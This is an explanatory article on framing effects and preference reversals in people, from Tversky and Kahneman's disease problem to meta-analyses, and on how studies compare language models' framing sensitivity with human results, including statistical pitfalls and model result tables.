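# Framing effects in AI preferences compared with human preference inconsistency

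## What are framing effects and preference reversals in people?

A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same options in different words. In a preference reversal, in the strict sense, someone chooses one option over another but puts a higher price on the option they turned down. Psychologists have studied both in people for about half a century. Economists and decision theorists took notice because they usually infer what people prefer from what they choose, and a choice that changes with the wording makes that inference doubtful. Researchers now put the same questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and compare the answers with human ones. These comparisons depend on the human results, which are less clear-cut than the textbook version.

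### The disease problem

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reported the example that most later work starts from. Students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia answered a short questionnaire in class. It asked them to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak of an unusual Asian disease, which experts expected to kill 600 people, and had to choose one of two programmes to combat it. One group of 152 students chose between Programs A and B, while a separate group of 155 read the same story and chose between Programs C and D.

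| Wording | Sure programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | A: 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | B: 1/3 probability that all 600 are saved, 2/3 that nobody is (28%) |
| Loss | C: 400 people will die (22%) | D: 1/3 probability that nobody dies, 2/3 that all 600 do (78%) |

A and C are the same programme, because if 200 of 600 people survive, the other 400 die. B and D are the same gamble. On average 200 people survive under any of the four, so there is nothing wrong with preferring either the sure programme or the gamble. But someone who prefers the sure programme under one wording should also prefer it under the other, and the students as a group did not.

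The framing gap is the share of people choosing the safe option under gain wording minus the share choosing it under loss wording. Here it is 72 minus 22, or 50 percentage points. Each student saw only one version, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have switched from the sure programme to the gamble if "saved" had been replaced with "die". Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern among university faculty and physicians.

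### How prospect theory explains the switch

In expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, a chooser assigns a utility to each outcome, weights it by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. People can like or dislike risk under this theory, so it can accommodate a majority for A or a majority for D. It cannot accommodate both in the same population, because 200 survivors have the same utility however the outcome is described.

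According to prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman had published two years earlier, people value gains and losses measured from a neutral reference point. Wording can move that point. Readers who see "saved" may start from 600 dead and count every survivor as a gain, while readers who see "die" may start from 600 alive and count every death as a loss.

The value curve flattens as gains or losses grow. The step from a $10 gain to a $20 gain feels bigger than the step from $110 to $120, and the same is true of losses. Saving 600 people therefore feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-third chance of saving 600 seems worse than saving 200 for certain. Similarly, 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths seems less bad than 400 certain deaths.

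Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, gives the formula that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992. The value of a gain x is x to the power 0.88. The value of a loss uses the same power, multiplied by −2.25. Taking the stated probabilities at face value, the disease problem comes out like this:

- Gain wording: v(200) ≈ 106 for the sure programme, against ⅓ × v(600) ≈ 93 for the gamble. The sure programme wins.
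- Loss wording: v(−400) ≈ −439 for the sure programme, against ⅔ × v(−600) ≈ −418 for the gamble. The gamble wins.

The fitted values come from choices about money, so the figures for lives are only an illustration. The switch in the disease problem comes from the bend in the curve together with the shifted reference point. People often attribute it to loss aversion, the tendency of losses to weigh more than gains of equal size, which the factor of 2.25 expresses. But that factor multiplies both loss options alike, and without it the gamble still has the higher value, at −186 against −195. Loss aversion matters when a single option mixes gains and losses, as in a coin toss for even stakes, which most people are reluctant to accept.

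Prospect theory also holds that people convert probabilities into decision weights, which overstate small probabilities and understate moderate and high ones but give certainty its full weight. According to Tversky and Kahneman, this makes a sure gain more attractive and a sure loss more painful, which reinforces the effect of the value function's curve.

Prospect theory gets the direction right but leaves a good deal unexplained. Kühberger points out that, read literally, it predicts that everyone offered A takes it and everyone offered D takes it. About a quarter of the students did not, and the theory has no account of error that would predict how many people deviate. The 1992 revision also predicts that the whole pattern reverses when probabilities are low, but a later meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) found no such reversal.

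### Two requirements of consistency, and some neighbouring effects

The students violated description invariance, the principle that a preference should not depend on how the options are described. Tversky and Kahneman recount in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that the modern theory of risky choice grew out of the logical analysis of games of chance, and that its founders meant it as a model of an ideal chooser. For such a chooser, description invariance hardly seems like an assumption. In their 1981 paper, Tversky and Kahneman compared it to looking at mountains. Which of two neighbouring peaks seems taller should not change as the viewer walks along the valley, though with real mountains it sometimes does.

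Preference reversals violate a separate requirement, procedure invariance. Choosing between two things, pricing each and rating each on a scale should all produce the same ranking. Someone who would choose a concert ticket over a book but pay more for the book violates this requirement, even though the descriptions of the options haven't changed. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated such reversals with gambles in 1971. Many writers, including Tversky and Kahneman, also use "reversal of preference" for a choice that switches when the wording changes. The two effects are worth distinguishing because a chooser could show one without the other.

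Attribute framing is simpler than gain-loss framing, which describes the same outcomes as what is saved or what is lost. In attribute framing, one feature of one thing gets a positive or a negative label. For example, people tend to judge ground beef more favourably when it is labelled 80% lean than when it is labelled 20% fat. Prospect theory's account of risk-taking doesn't apply here because there is no risk. The usual explanation is that "lean" calls up pleasant thoughts and "fat" unpleasant ones. Kühberger notes that the effect weakens or vanishes once people have consumed the product as well as read its label.

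People often confuse framing with the reflection effect, which is a change in attitude to risk when real gains are replaced by real losses of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman offered 150 people a choice between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and 84% took the sure gain. The same people chose between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000, and 87% took the gamble. (The two decisions are not exact mirror images, but they show the pattern.) A person can consistently be cautious about gains and bold about losses, because gaining money and losing it are different outcomes. People are inconsistent when wording alone makes them treat the same outcome as a gain on one occasion and a loss on another. The result in the disease problem requires both opposite attitudes to gains and losses and a description that determines which attitude applies.

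In that pair of money decisions, nearly three quarters of the respondents picked the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens, but only 3% picked it. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined options to a new group of 86 people, all 86 chose the better one. Unlike the disease problem, then, this problem has a plainly wrong answer, and most people chose it when the decisions were described separately. A version with real payoffs gave a similar pattern.

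### How large the human effect is, and what shrinks it

Researchers usually report the size of these effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Kühberger published the first comprehensive meta-analysis in 1998, covering more than 100 studies and about 30,000 people. It combined several kinds of framing task and found d = 0.31. In 2018, he and a colleague did another meta-analysis that corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results and leave failures unpublished. Their estimate rose to 0.52, although such corrections normally lower an estimate. Between these two analyses, *A meta-analytic review of framming effect*, by Piñon and Gambara, pooled 51 studies and separated the types of framing, finding 0.44 for risky choices and 0.26 for attribute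 framing.

The Many Labs project of 2014 probably provides the cleanest single estimate of the framing effect's size. Teams around the world reran well-known psychology experiments and pooled the results regardless of outcome. For the disease problem, they found an effect of d = 0.60 across 6,344 people in 36 samples.

*The effects of framing, reflection, probability, and payoff on risk preference* (Kühberger and colleagues, 1999) pooled more than 40 studies modelled on the disease problem. On average, 63% of people took the sure gain and 41% took the sure loss, a framing gap of 22 points. A large experiment from 2022 varied almost everything about the problem, including what was at stake (lives, money, animals or crops), the amounts, the probabilities (thirteen in all), the order of the options and the layout. The average gap was about 26 points and held up across nearly all the variations.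 The 50-point gap from 1981 is therefore at the top of the human range, and about twice too large to use as the measure of a normal human response.

The 2020 pandemic put people in a situation resembling the disease problem. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries and found a framing effect of d = 0.69, somewhat above the Many Labs figure. People who reported more stress or more worry about the virus showed slightly larger effects. The participants came through social media, so the national samples are not representative. A later analysis with more than 100,000 participants draws on the same survey, so the two count as one piece of evidence, although the later one is sometimes cited as further support.

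Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, did not clearly reproduce the effect when he put a rewritten version of the problem to 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020. He asked them to imagine being in charge of their state's pandemic policy, with 600 deaths a week at stake if all restrictions ended. The gap between the gain and loss versions was about 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. His gain version spoke of saving 200 "of those 600 people", which makes it easier to see that 400 would die. That may have reduced the gap, but Gaines doubts that it was the main reason, because answers to his loss version, which had no such addition, differed more from the original results. He also collected 11 other estimates made during 2020. Most were at least as large as the Many Labs result, and none matched the original. The effect is solid, but not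 every paraphrase of the problem produces it.

The framing effect depends heavily on what the descriptions leave out. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, while the risky option spells out both of its possible results. Kühberger reports, from his own work and that of others, that the effect has often disappeared when experimenters complete the sure option ("200 saved and 400 not saved") or give only one of the risky option's two outcomes. This fits fuzzy-trace theory, a rival to prospect theory that needs no value curve and holds that people drop the numbers and keep the gist. In the gain version, the gist is a choice between "some people saved" and "some saved or nobody saved", so people prefer the sure option. In the loss version, it is a choice between "some die" and "some die or nobody dies", so they prefer the risky one.

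Missing information in the descriptions of options explains part of the framing effect, but not all of it. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested 81 variants of the comparison in samples of 906 and 521 people. The usual pattern could grow, vanish or reverse depending on which facts the descriptions included, which seemed to support the gist account. But a framing effect also appeared between options with complete descriptions, where the gist account predicts none. Only 97 people had seen those descriptions, so DeKay (2026), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, ran a replication with 1,697 people, 477 of whom chose between complete descriptions, and found the effect again.

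Familiarity also weakens the effect, but doesn't eliminate it. In the pandemic survey, Rachev and colleagues asked participants whether they recognised the question. The 6,946 who did showed a smaller framing effect than those who did not. The difference was 0.28 on a log-odds scale, and the effect in the whole sample was 1.24. Participants who were unsure also showed a smaller effect.

It is less clear whether careful thought reduces framing effects. Some experiments that made people deliberate found smaller effects, but Kühberger finds no consistent link with a person's thinking style, and skill with numbers makes little difference. Real stakes do not remove the effect either. In one experiment he and his colleagues ran with both real and hypothetical money, the effect appeared for larger sums, but for small sums people gambled regardless of the framing.

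### A stored ranking, or a preference built on the spot

A person who answers inconsistently might still have a settled ranking of the options and report it with some error. Economists express this idea in random-utility models, in which each option has a fixed worth to the person, small random errors affect each comparison, and the person picks the option they value more more often than not. In *Position*, a paper on the human ratings that developers use to tune language models, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts. On this reading, the rater has a weak preference for A, and the 75% rate measures its strength.

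Error of that sort can explain why someone wavers, but not the disease problem, because random errors would not consistently favour the sure programme when the text says "saved" and the gamble when it says "die". To keep the idea of a stored ranking, one has to add that wording shifts people's answers in a predictable direction. It is then hard to say which wording reveals the true ranking, since "saved" is no more neutral than "die". The natural candidate is a description that states both halves of every outcome, but DeKay found that people's choices still depended on the frame with such descriptions.

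The other reading, which comes mainly from Slovic's 1995 work on "the construction of preference", is that people often form a preference while answering, from whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already have. Those considerations depend on the wording of the question and on whether the answer is a choice, a price or a rating, so this reading can account for both framing effects and preference reversals. Constructed preferences are not arbitrary, because the considerations behind them can be things the person really cares about, such as saving lives for certain or not giving up on anyone. For this reason, Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish them from non-attitudes, which are answers people give to be cooperative when they have no view. People also don't need to construct a preference in every case, such as when the choice is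 between saving 600 people for certain and saving 200.

Query theory, which dates from 2007, turns this general idea into a mechanism that experiments can test. It holds that people choose by silently asking themselves why they should take each option and recalling reasons in answer. Recalling reasons for one option interferes with recalling reasons for the other, so the option considered first gathers more reasons and tends to be chosen. The frame influences which option people consider first. "200 people will be saved" makes it natural to start with reasons for the sure programme, while "400 people will die" makes it natural to start with reasons for the gamble.

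*A meta analysis of query theory* combined 27 papers on this account. Across 11,202 participants, the frame shifted the order in which reasons came to mind (d = 0.34). The order and content of the reasons accounted for part of the frame's influence on choice, which leaves room for other mechanisms. For example, the wording may carry a hint. People tend to say "200 saved" when 200 is more than expected, so a listener may take the phrase as an implicit recommendation. In that case, switching choices between frames need not be irrational.

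### What a language model is

A language model takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions, so developers tune it further using examples of good answers and human judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers train a separate "reward model" to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model.

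The model writes an answer one token at a time, normally drawing each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. Close to zero, the most probable token is nearly always chosen, and at higher settings less probable ones are chosen more often. The same question can therefore produce "Program A" one time and "Program B" the next, so researchers commonly ask it many times and count the answers.

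A model answers each request using only its fixed parameters and the text in that request. If an experimenter sends the gain version of the disease problem in one request and the loss version in another, the model has no record of the first when it answers the second. Chatbots seem to remember a conversation because the software resends the earlier turns with every new message, and some products also add saved notes about the user. A student who gets both versions an hour apart may notice the connection and try to be consistent, but a model that gets them in separate requests can't.

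Models also differ in how much they reason before answering. A conversational model answers without a long reasoning step, while a reasoning model has had extra training to work through a problem first, in text that may be many times longer than the final reply. Many current systems can do either, and the user or the software sets how much they reason. In the disease problem, a line or two of reasoning is enough to convert "200 saved" into "400 dead".

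## How can a model's inconsistency be compared fairly with a person's?

Tversky and Kahneman put the disease problem to 307 students and took one answer from each. Researchers testing language models usually ask one model the same question dozens or hundreds of times in separate requests. Both methods produce a percentage, but the first is the share of people who chose an option and the second is how often a single model chose it. A fair comparison has to allow for that difference.

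### What a share of 70% means

If 70% of the people in a human study pick the sure programme, and each person answers only once, we can't tell how firmly any of them prefers it. Perhaps 70% would pick it every time and the rest never would, or perhaps everyone would pick it seven times out of ten.

For a model, 70% means that this one system, given this exact text and these settings, has a probability of about 0.7 of answering with the sure programme. The figure also depends on the temperature, a setting that has no equivalent in human studies. If a model has to answer with a single letter, A or B, the share of A answers over many runs at temperature 1 approaches the probability the model computed for A. At temperatures near zero, 70% becomes nearly 100%. A model that gives the sure programme 55% under gain wording and 45% under loss wording has a framing gap of 10 points at temperature 1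 and nearly 100 points at temperature 0. If the figures are 95% and 55%, the same change in temperature shrinks the gap from 40 points to almost none.

The shares can still be compared if it is clear what each one represents. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, asked 20 models each question ten times and pooled the choices of 360 human participants into a single distribution. This is reasonable for testing whether a model could stand in for a crowd, but less suitable for measuring "decisiveness", which they define as the average share that goes to the more popular option. If 360 people are each certain of their answer but split 60 to 40, the crowd scores 0.6, while a single model that is just as certain scores 1. They found that models are more decisive than people, but part of that difference may come from people disagreeing with each other rather than from individuals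 being unsure.

A group can also look inconsistent when none of its members is. Suppose two of three people prefer a book to a concert ticket, and would each pay $10 for the book and $9 for the ticket. The third prefers the ticket, and would pay $30 for it and $5 for the book. Each person prefers the item they would pay more for, but the majority chooses the book while the average price is higher for the ticket ($16 against about $8).

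The disease problem shows that many students would have switched, provided the two groups were alike. But the gap between the groups measures only the net effect, so a gap of zero could mean that nobody would have switched or that equal numbers would have switched in opposite directions.

On this point, a model's answers are better evidence than a crowd's because the same parameters produce the answers to both versions, but they are weaker evidence about anything beyond that model. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, warns against analysing 1,000 answers from one model as if they came from 1,000 independent participants, because the resulting confidence intervals are far too narrow. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) goes further and denies that repeats of a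 prompt are independent trials, because they sample the same distribution. This seems to overstate the problem. Separate draws from one model's distribution are independent, just as tosses of one coin are, though they are evidence only about that model.

Having one model play many characters doesn't solve this, because the characters all come from the same parameters. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) counts 60 "LLM-participants" for each model and checks whether it has enough data by separately resampling participants and the trials within each participant. This is a sensible way to find where the noise comes from, but it doesn't make the 60 participants independent. Testing more models helps somewhat, though models also resemble each other because developers train them on much of the same text.

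### The framing gap and its margin of error

The framing gap needs only two shares, so researchers can calculate it for people and models alike. Suppose a model picks the safe option in 90 of 100 runs under gain wording and in 40 of 100 under loss wording. The gap is 90 minus 40, or 50 percentage points. Another 200 runs would give a slightly different figure. The usual margin of error, for a 95% confidence interval, is

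1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 100) ≈ 0.11

or about 11 points, so the interval runs from 39 to 61. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, use a variant called Newcombe's method, which copes better with shares close to 0 or 100%. Here it gives 38 to 60.

An interval that includes zero does not show that wording has no effect, because the experiment may have been too small to detect one. Chandramouli and Gernand therefore set a threshold of 10 points in advance. They call a model "swayed" if its gap is at least 10 points and the interval excludes zero, and "within threshold" only if the whole interval lies between −10 and +10. Any other result is inconclusive. If both shares are near 50%, 100 runs per wording give a margin of about 14 points, so even a measured gap of zero is inconclusive.

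Now suppose the experimenter writes two more loss-worded versions of the question, keeping the numbers and the mention of deaths but changing the phrasing. The model picks the safe option 70% of the time with one and 85% with the other. The average over the three loss-worded versions is 65%, so the gap falls from 50 points to 25. The standard deviation of the three shares, a measure of their spread, is 23 points. Wording unrelated to gains and losses therefore affects the model's choices nearly as much as the frame does.

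The confidence interval doesn't reflect this. With 300 loss-worded runs instead of 100, the margin of error shrinks to about 8 points, but that margin applies only to these particular sentences. For estimating how the model would respond to loss wording in general, the experimenter has a sample of three paraphrases, and the margin is about 57 points, even if the gain share is treated as fixed at 90%. A million more runs of the same paraphrases would hardly reduce this wider margin, although they would shrink the 8-point margin to almost nothing.

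These figures are invented but plausible. When Chandramouli and Gernand compared their original wording with two paraphrases, the framing gap differed between versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. They note that their intervals mainly reflect variation between repeated runs, not uncertainty about new scenarios.

### Random variation and systematic inconsistency

A model shows random variation if it answers A on one run and B on the next when given identical text. It is systematically inconsistent if changing something in the question that shouldn't matter shifts its answers in a repeatable direction.

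Repeating the prompt reduces random variation in the average, because chance errors in both directions cancel out. For a share near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 points after 100 runs and 1 point after 10,000. But every repeat has the same phrasing, labels and option order, which push every answer the same way. The average settles on the model's share for that prompt, just as repeated readings from a bathroom scale that is 3 kg out average to a weight that is 3 kg wrong. As Lin points out, a test can therefore give highly reproducible scores and still be biased.

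Setting the temperature to zero doesn't help either, because it hides most of the random variation and leaves other wordings untested. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, adds that answers can vary even at that setting because of rounding differences in the computation and unannounced updates by the provider.

Systematic inconsistency can have causes other than the frame. Lin cites an experiment in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' choices in moral dilemmas, even though the change had nothing to do with gains and losses. To attribute a gap to the frame, an experimenter has to show that the gap stays in the same direction when the labels, order and phrasing change.

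Random variation is harder to isolate in people than in models. Unlike a model, a person who answers the same question twice may remember the first answer, so the two answers may not be independent. Researchers instead rely on large numbers of people, and when each person answers several questions, they have to account for those answers being related. Chandramouli and Gernand also tested 198 students, who made four decisions each. To estimate the margin of error, they resampled whole students, keeping each student's four decisions together.

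### Controls

The two wordings in a framing test have to describe the same outcomes, but some studies use "framing" more broadly. In the experiment by Ge and colleagues, the gain version offers a chance of winning money and the loss version a chance of losing it, so the experiment tests for a reflection effect. Someone who always takes the sure thing among gains and always gambles among losses would get the highest possible consistency score.

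*Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts* (Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky, 2025) reframes a sentence by adding a clause, so that "I won the highest prize" becomes "I won the highest prize, although I lost all my friends on the way". Because the clause adds a new fact, a reader who changes their mind about the sentence isn't being inconsistent. Both studies make informative comparisons between people and models, but neither tests description invariance.

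Once the outcomes match, each frame needs several paraphrases, as the invented example showed. Each topic also has to appear in both frames. Chandramouli and Gernand's original scenarios described a disease outbreak and a threatened reserve fund as gains, and a storm and a wildfire as losses. A model might gamble more in the loss scenarios because it places less value on equipment and trees than on people and savings. They therefore wrote a mirrored version of each scenario, with the same facts in the opposite frame, and gave both versions to the models. The students saw only the original four, with the two gain scenarios always first. Their answers to the gain and loss scenarios could therefore differ because of the topic, the order or tiredness as well as the wording, and Chandramouli and Gernand decline to compare the size of this difference with the models'.

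The options have to appear in both orders because many models show a position effect, a tendency to pick an option because of where it stands in the list. For example, a model that always answers A will show a framing gap of 100 points if the safe option is A under gain wording and B under loss wording, even if it has no sensitivity to gains and losses. If the safe option is always A, the gap is zero and the model appears to strongly prefer the safe option. If the order is random, the gap is still about zero, but the model picks the safe option about half the time and appears indifferent. Only a breakdown of the answers by position shows that the model is choosing by position.

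A model that always picks the safe option, regardless of the order in which the options are listed, also has a gap of zero. It might have a strong and stable preference, or it might recommend caution out of habit without weighing the numbers. To tell these apart, an experimenter can add questions in which the gamble is plainly better, such as a 99% chance of saving all 600 people against saving 200 for certain. If the model still picks the safe option, its zero gap on the original question is poor evidence that it recognizes the two wordings as equivalent.

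People and models also need the same items and the same ways of answering. Lior and colleagues used the same 1,000 statements for both, but people had to call each one positive or negative, while models could also answer "neutral". Chandramouli and Gernand let students and models read extra information on cards before deciding. The students opened one card at a time and could stop whenever they liked, but the models had to name all their cards before reading any.

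A fair comparison also needs human answers that people gave themselves. Crowd workers sometimes use chatbots for their tasks, which would make people and models look more alike than they are. To check for this, Lior and colleagues had eight graduate students label 160 statements without chatbots and compared their labels with the crowd's. They also found that crowd workers disagreed with each other more than models did, as one would expect if the workers answered for themselves.

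### Four grades of likeness

"The model shows a human-like framing effect" can refer to any of four degrees of similarity, and evidence for one may not support the others.

1. Same direction: the model, like most groups of people, picks the safe option more often under gain wording than under loss wording.
2. Similar size: the model's framing gap is close to the human one.
3. Same pattern from item to item: the questions on which wording affects people most are also those on which it affects the model most.
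4. Same response to conditions: whatever strengthens or weakens the effect in people does the same in the model.

Answers can shift in only two directions, so a model whose answers shifted with the wording for some unrelated reason would, by chance, shift in the same direction as people half the time.

The human benchmark for the size of the effect is an average gap of 22 to 26 percentage points, but the two shares behind the gap should be compared as well. In the pooled human studies, 63% of people took the safe option under gain wording and 41% under loss wording. A model with shares of 99% and 77% would have the same 22-point gap but be far more cautious. It would also be more sensitive to wording when measured by the odds, the number of safe choices for each risky one. Changing from loss to gain wording multiplies the odds by about 2.5 for the people and about 30 for the model. Neither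 scale is the correct one, so a claim that the effects are similar in size should hold on both.

Cohen's d is a poor measure for comparing framing effects in people and models, especially when they give ratings instead of choices. It divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which comes largely from differences between individuals in people, but from random sampling in a model, where it shrinks as the temperature falls. If people's average ratings are 5.5 under one wording and 4.5 under another, with a standard deviation of 1.5, d is 0.67. A model that averages 5.1 and 4.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a d of 2, although the wording changed its ratings only a fifth as much.

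A model can match how people's choices vary from question to question without matching how often they choose each option. If people choose the safe option 60%, 40% and 20% of the time on three questions and a model does so 90%, 70% and 50% of the time, the correlation is perfect although the model is 30 points too high on every question. If people are at 55%, 50% and 45% and the model is at 45%, 50% and 55%, the percentages are close but the pattern is reversed. Ge and colleagues therefore report both the average squared difference between the percentages and their correlation, and treat the correlation as more important.

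A correlation needs many varied items. Ge and colleagues built all their questions from only three pairs of gambles, while Lior and colleagues had 1,000 statements. Noise in the human data also limits how high the correlation can go. According to Lin, it cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability, so a measure with a reliability of 0.40 allows at most 0.63 even against a perfect standard. Lior and colleagues had five people judge each statement, which gives only a rough estimate of what people in general would say. A correlation of 0.6 between model and people might therefore be mediocre or close to the maximum. The natural comparison is how well one group of people predicts another.

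The most informative comparison is how the model and people respond to changes in the task, because two different processes can produce the same gap but are less likely to react alike to those changes. In people, the framing effect often disappears when the sure option states both what is saved and what is lost, shrinks among those who recognise the problem, and persists when the choice has real consequences. A model that had only learned published descriptions of the disease problem from its training text could reproduce the direction and even the size of the effect without reacting to any of these changes as people do.

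In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small wording changes that greatly changed the meaning of psychological test items, and found that models' answers then diverged notably from people's. This happened even with CENTAUR, which its developers had tuned on human answers from psychology experiments.

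## Do models switch between gain and loss wording as people do?

Conversational models usually change their choices between gain and loss wording in the same direction as people, and often by a wider margin. In 2023, Binz and Schulz reported a framing effect on classic problems in GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most conversational models tested since then show one too. Reasoning models hardly reacted to the frame in one large experiment, but in another they reacted about as much as other models did. Both experiments changed more than the wording, so neither shows whether reasoning models violate description invariance.

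### Direction and size

Chandramouli and Gernand ran the best-controlled test of wording in November 2026. They collected 11,519 choices from six models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (with reasoning off), Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Their scenarios put 600 people, 600 units of municipal equipment, 600 hectares of forest or a $600,000 reserve fund at risk. The safe option kept a third for certain, and the risky one kept everything or nothing. For the people and the equipment, the risky option had a one-in-three chance of success. For the forest and the fund, the chance was unknown but plausibly between 10% and 50%. Each topic appeared in both gain and loss wording, and the order of the options was random, so neither topic nor order can explain a difference between the two wordings.

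With nothing else to read, the models chose as follows, in 120 runs per wording (the gaps come from unrounded shares):

| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Framing gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 |

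All six models tend to shift their choices between gain and loss wording in the same direction as people do. This holds when the original four scenarios and their mirror images are analyzed separately, with every gap at least 23 points.

Five of the six models shift much more than people do. On average, people choose the safe option 22 to 26 percentage points more often under gain wording than under loss wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap is close to that, while Llama 4 Maverick's is about three times as large. But Gemini's shift is also much larger than people's when measured in odds. Going from loss to gain wording multiplies its odds of a safe choice by about 12, compared with about 2.5 for people, because its share of safe choices rises from 70% to nearly 100%. Under gain wording, four of the six models took the safe option at least 97% of the time, compared with 63% of people in studies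 modelled on the disease problem, though part of this difference comes from comparing single models with groups of people.

The 198 students who answered the same scenarios may not offer a better comparison with the models than averages from older studies do, because they saw each topic in only one frame and always saw the gain scenarios first. Across all 792 decisions, they took the safe option 67% of the time in the gain scenarios and 56% in the loss scenarios. The topics alone could produce an 11-point difference. For example, after reading some extra information, GPT-4o-mini took the safe option in 53 of 90 runs for the storm but only 19 of 90 for the fund, although both versions were worded as losses. The students also seem to have tired, since they opened the maximum of four information cards in 54% of the gain decisions but only 34% of the later loss decisions.

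Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, used a test published by Kahneman and Tversky in 1979 that also keeps the outcomes the same. In one version, you have received $1,000 and must choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the other, you have received $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, the sure option leaves you $1,500 richer and the gamble leaves you either $1,000 or $2,000 richer. Most people take the sure option in the first version and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B took the sure option in both versions every time.

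Three models therefore had a framing gap of 100 points, and one had a gap of zero. The temperature of 0.5 may exaggerate the contrast. Unusually, a single prompt contained both versions, with an instruction to treat them as completely separate, so the three models switched even though both sets of amounts were in the prompt. However, presenting the versions together may have made a famous problem easier to recognise, and a model that recognises it can repeat the published human answer.

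### Gains turned into real losses

Ge and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are nearly immune to the frame and to the order of the options, whereas conversational models react to both and are more sensitive to the frame than people are. Their 20 models include seven widely used systems, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and 13 smaller open ones, nine of which are versions of a single family called Olmo 3. The models and 360 people from an online panel chose between the same three pairs of gambles:

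- a 33% chance of 100, or a 34% chance of 96
- an 80% chance of 5,000, or 3,500 for certain
- a 10% chance of 7, or a 20% chance of 4

Ge and colleagues made the loss versions by putting the word "Lose" in front of each amount, so this is a test of the reflection effect.

Their measure of frame consistency fits this design, but it is easy to misread. Let p be the share of answers that go to the first option in a pair. The score is 1 minus the average distance between p in the gain version and 1 − p in the loss version, so a complete reversal scores 1. On the second pair, three very different choosers get that score. One maximises the average payoff, taking the 80% chance of gaining 5,000, which is worth 4,000 on average, but choosing the certain loss of 3,500. Another behaves as prospect theory predicts and makes the opposite choice both times. The third tosses a coin. Someone who dislikes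 risk and takes the sure option in both versions scores 0, even though those choices are consistent.

This weakens the claim that people are less sensitive to the frame than conversational models are. In the version of prospect theory that Ge and colleagues fitted to the human answers, people's choices among losses were close to random, though the estimate is very imprecise. A group that splits about evenly on losses, and not too unevenly on gains, gets a high score even if its members react strongly to the difference between gains and losses.

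The low scores of the conversational models may also partly reflect a position effect, because the order of the options strongly influenced their choices.

### The pattern from question to question

The division into two kinds of model is better supported because it doesn't depend on that score. Ge and colleagues correlated the models' choices across all the versions of their questions. Among the widely used systems, correlations were above 0.8 between models of the same kind and typically about 0.6 or lower between the two kinds. The reasoning models' choices also had correlations between 0.86 and 1 with those of an imaginary chooser who always maximises the average payoff, while the conversational models' correlations with that chooser stayed below 0.5.

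Neither the conversational models nor the reasoning models resembled people. The highest correlation with the human answers was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the reasoning models were further from people than the conversational ones. The human answers had a correlation of only 0.14 with those of the payoff maximiser. Ge and colleagues attribute this to their choice of gambles, which bring out human departures from the theory.

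Some of the distance between models and people may be noise. People gave 2,160 answers, six each, to 108 versions of the questions, not counting requests for explanations. If spread evenly, that is about 20 answers per version, which gives each share a margin of error of about 22 points. With data that noisy, and only three pairs of gambles, it is safer to conclude that these models failed to match people on these questions than that 0.42 measures how human they are.

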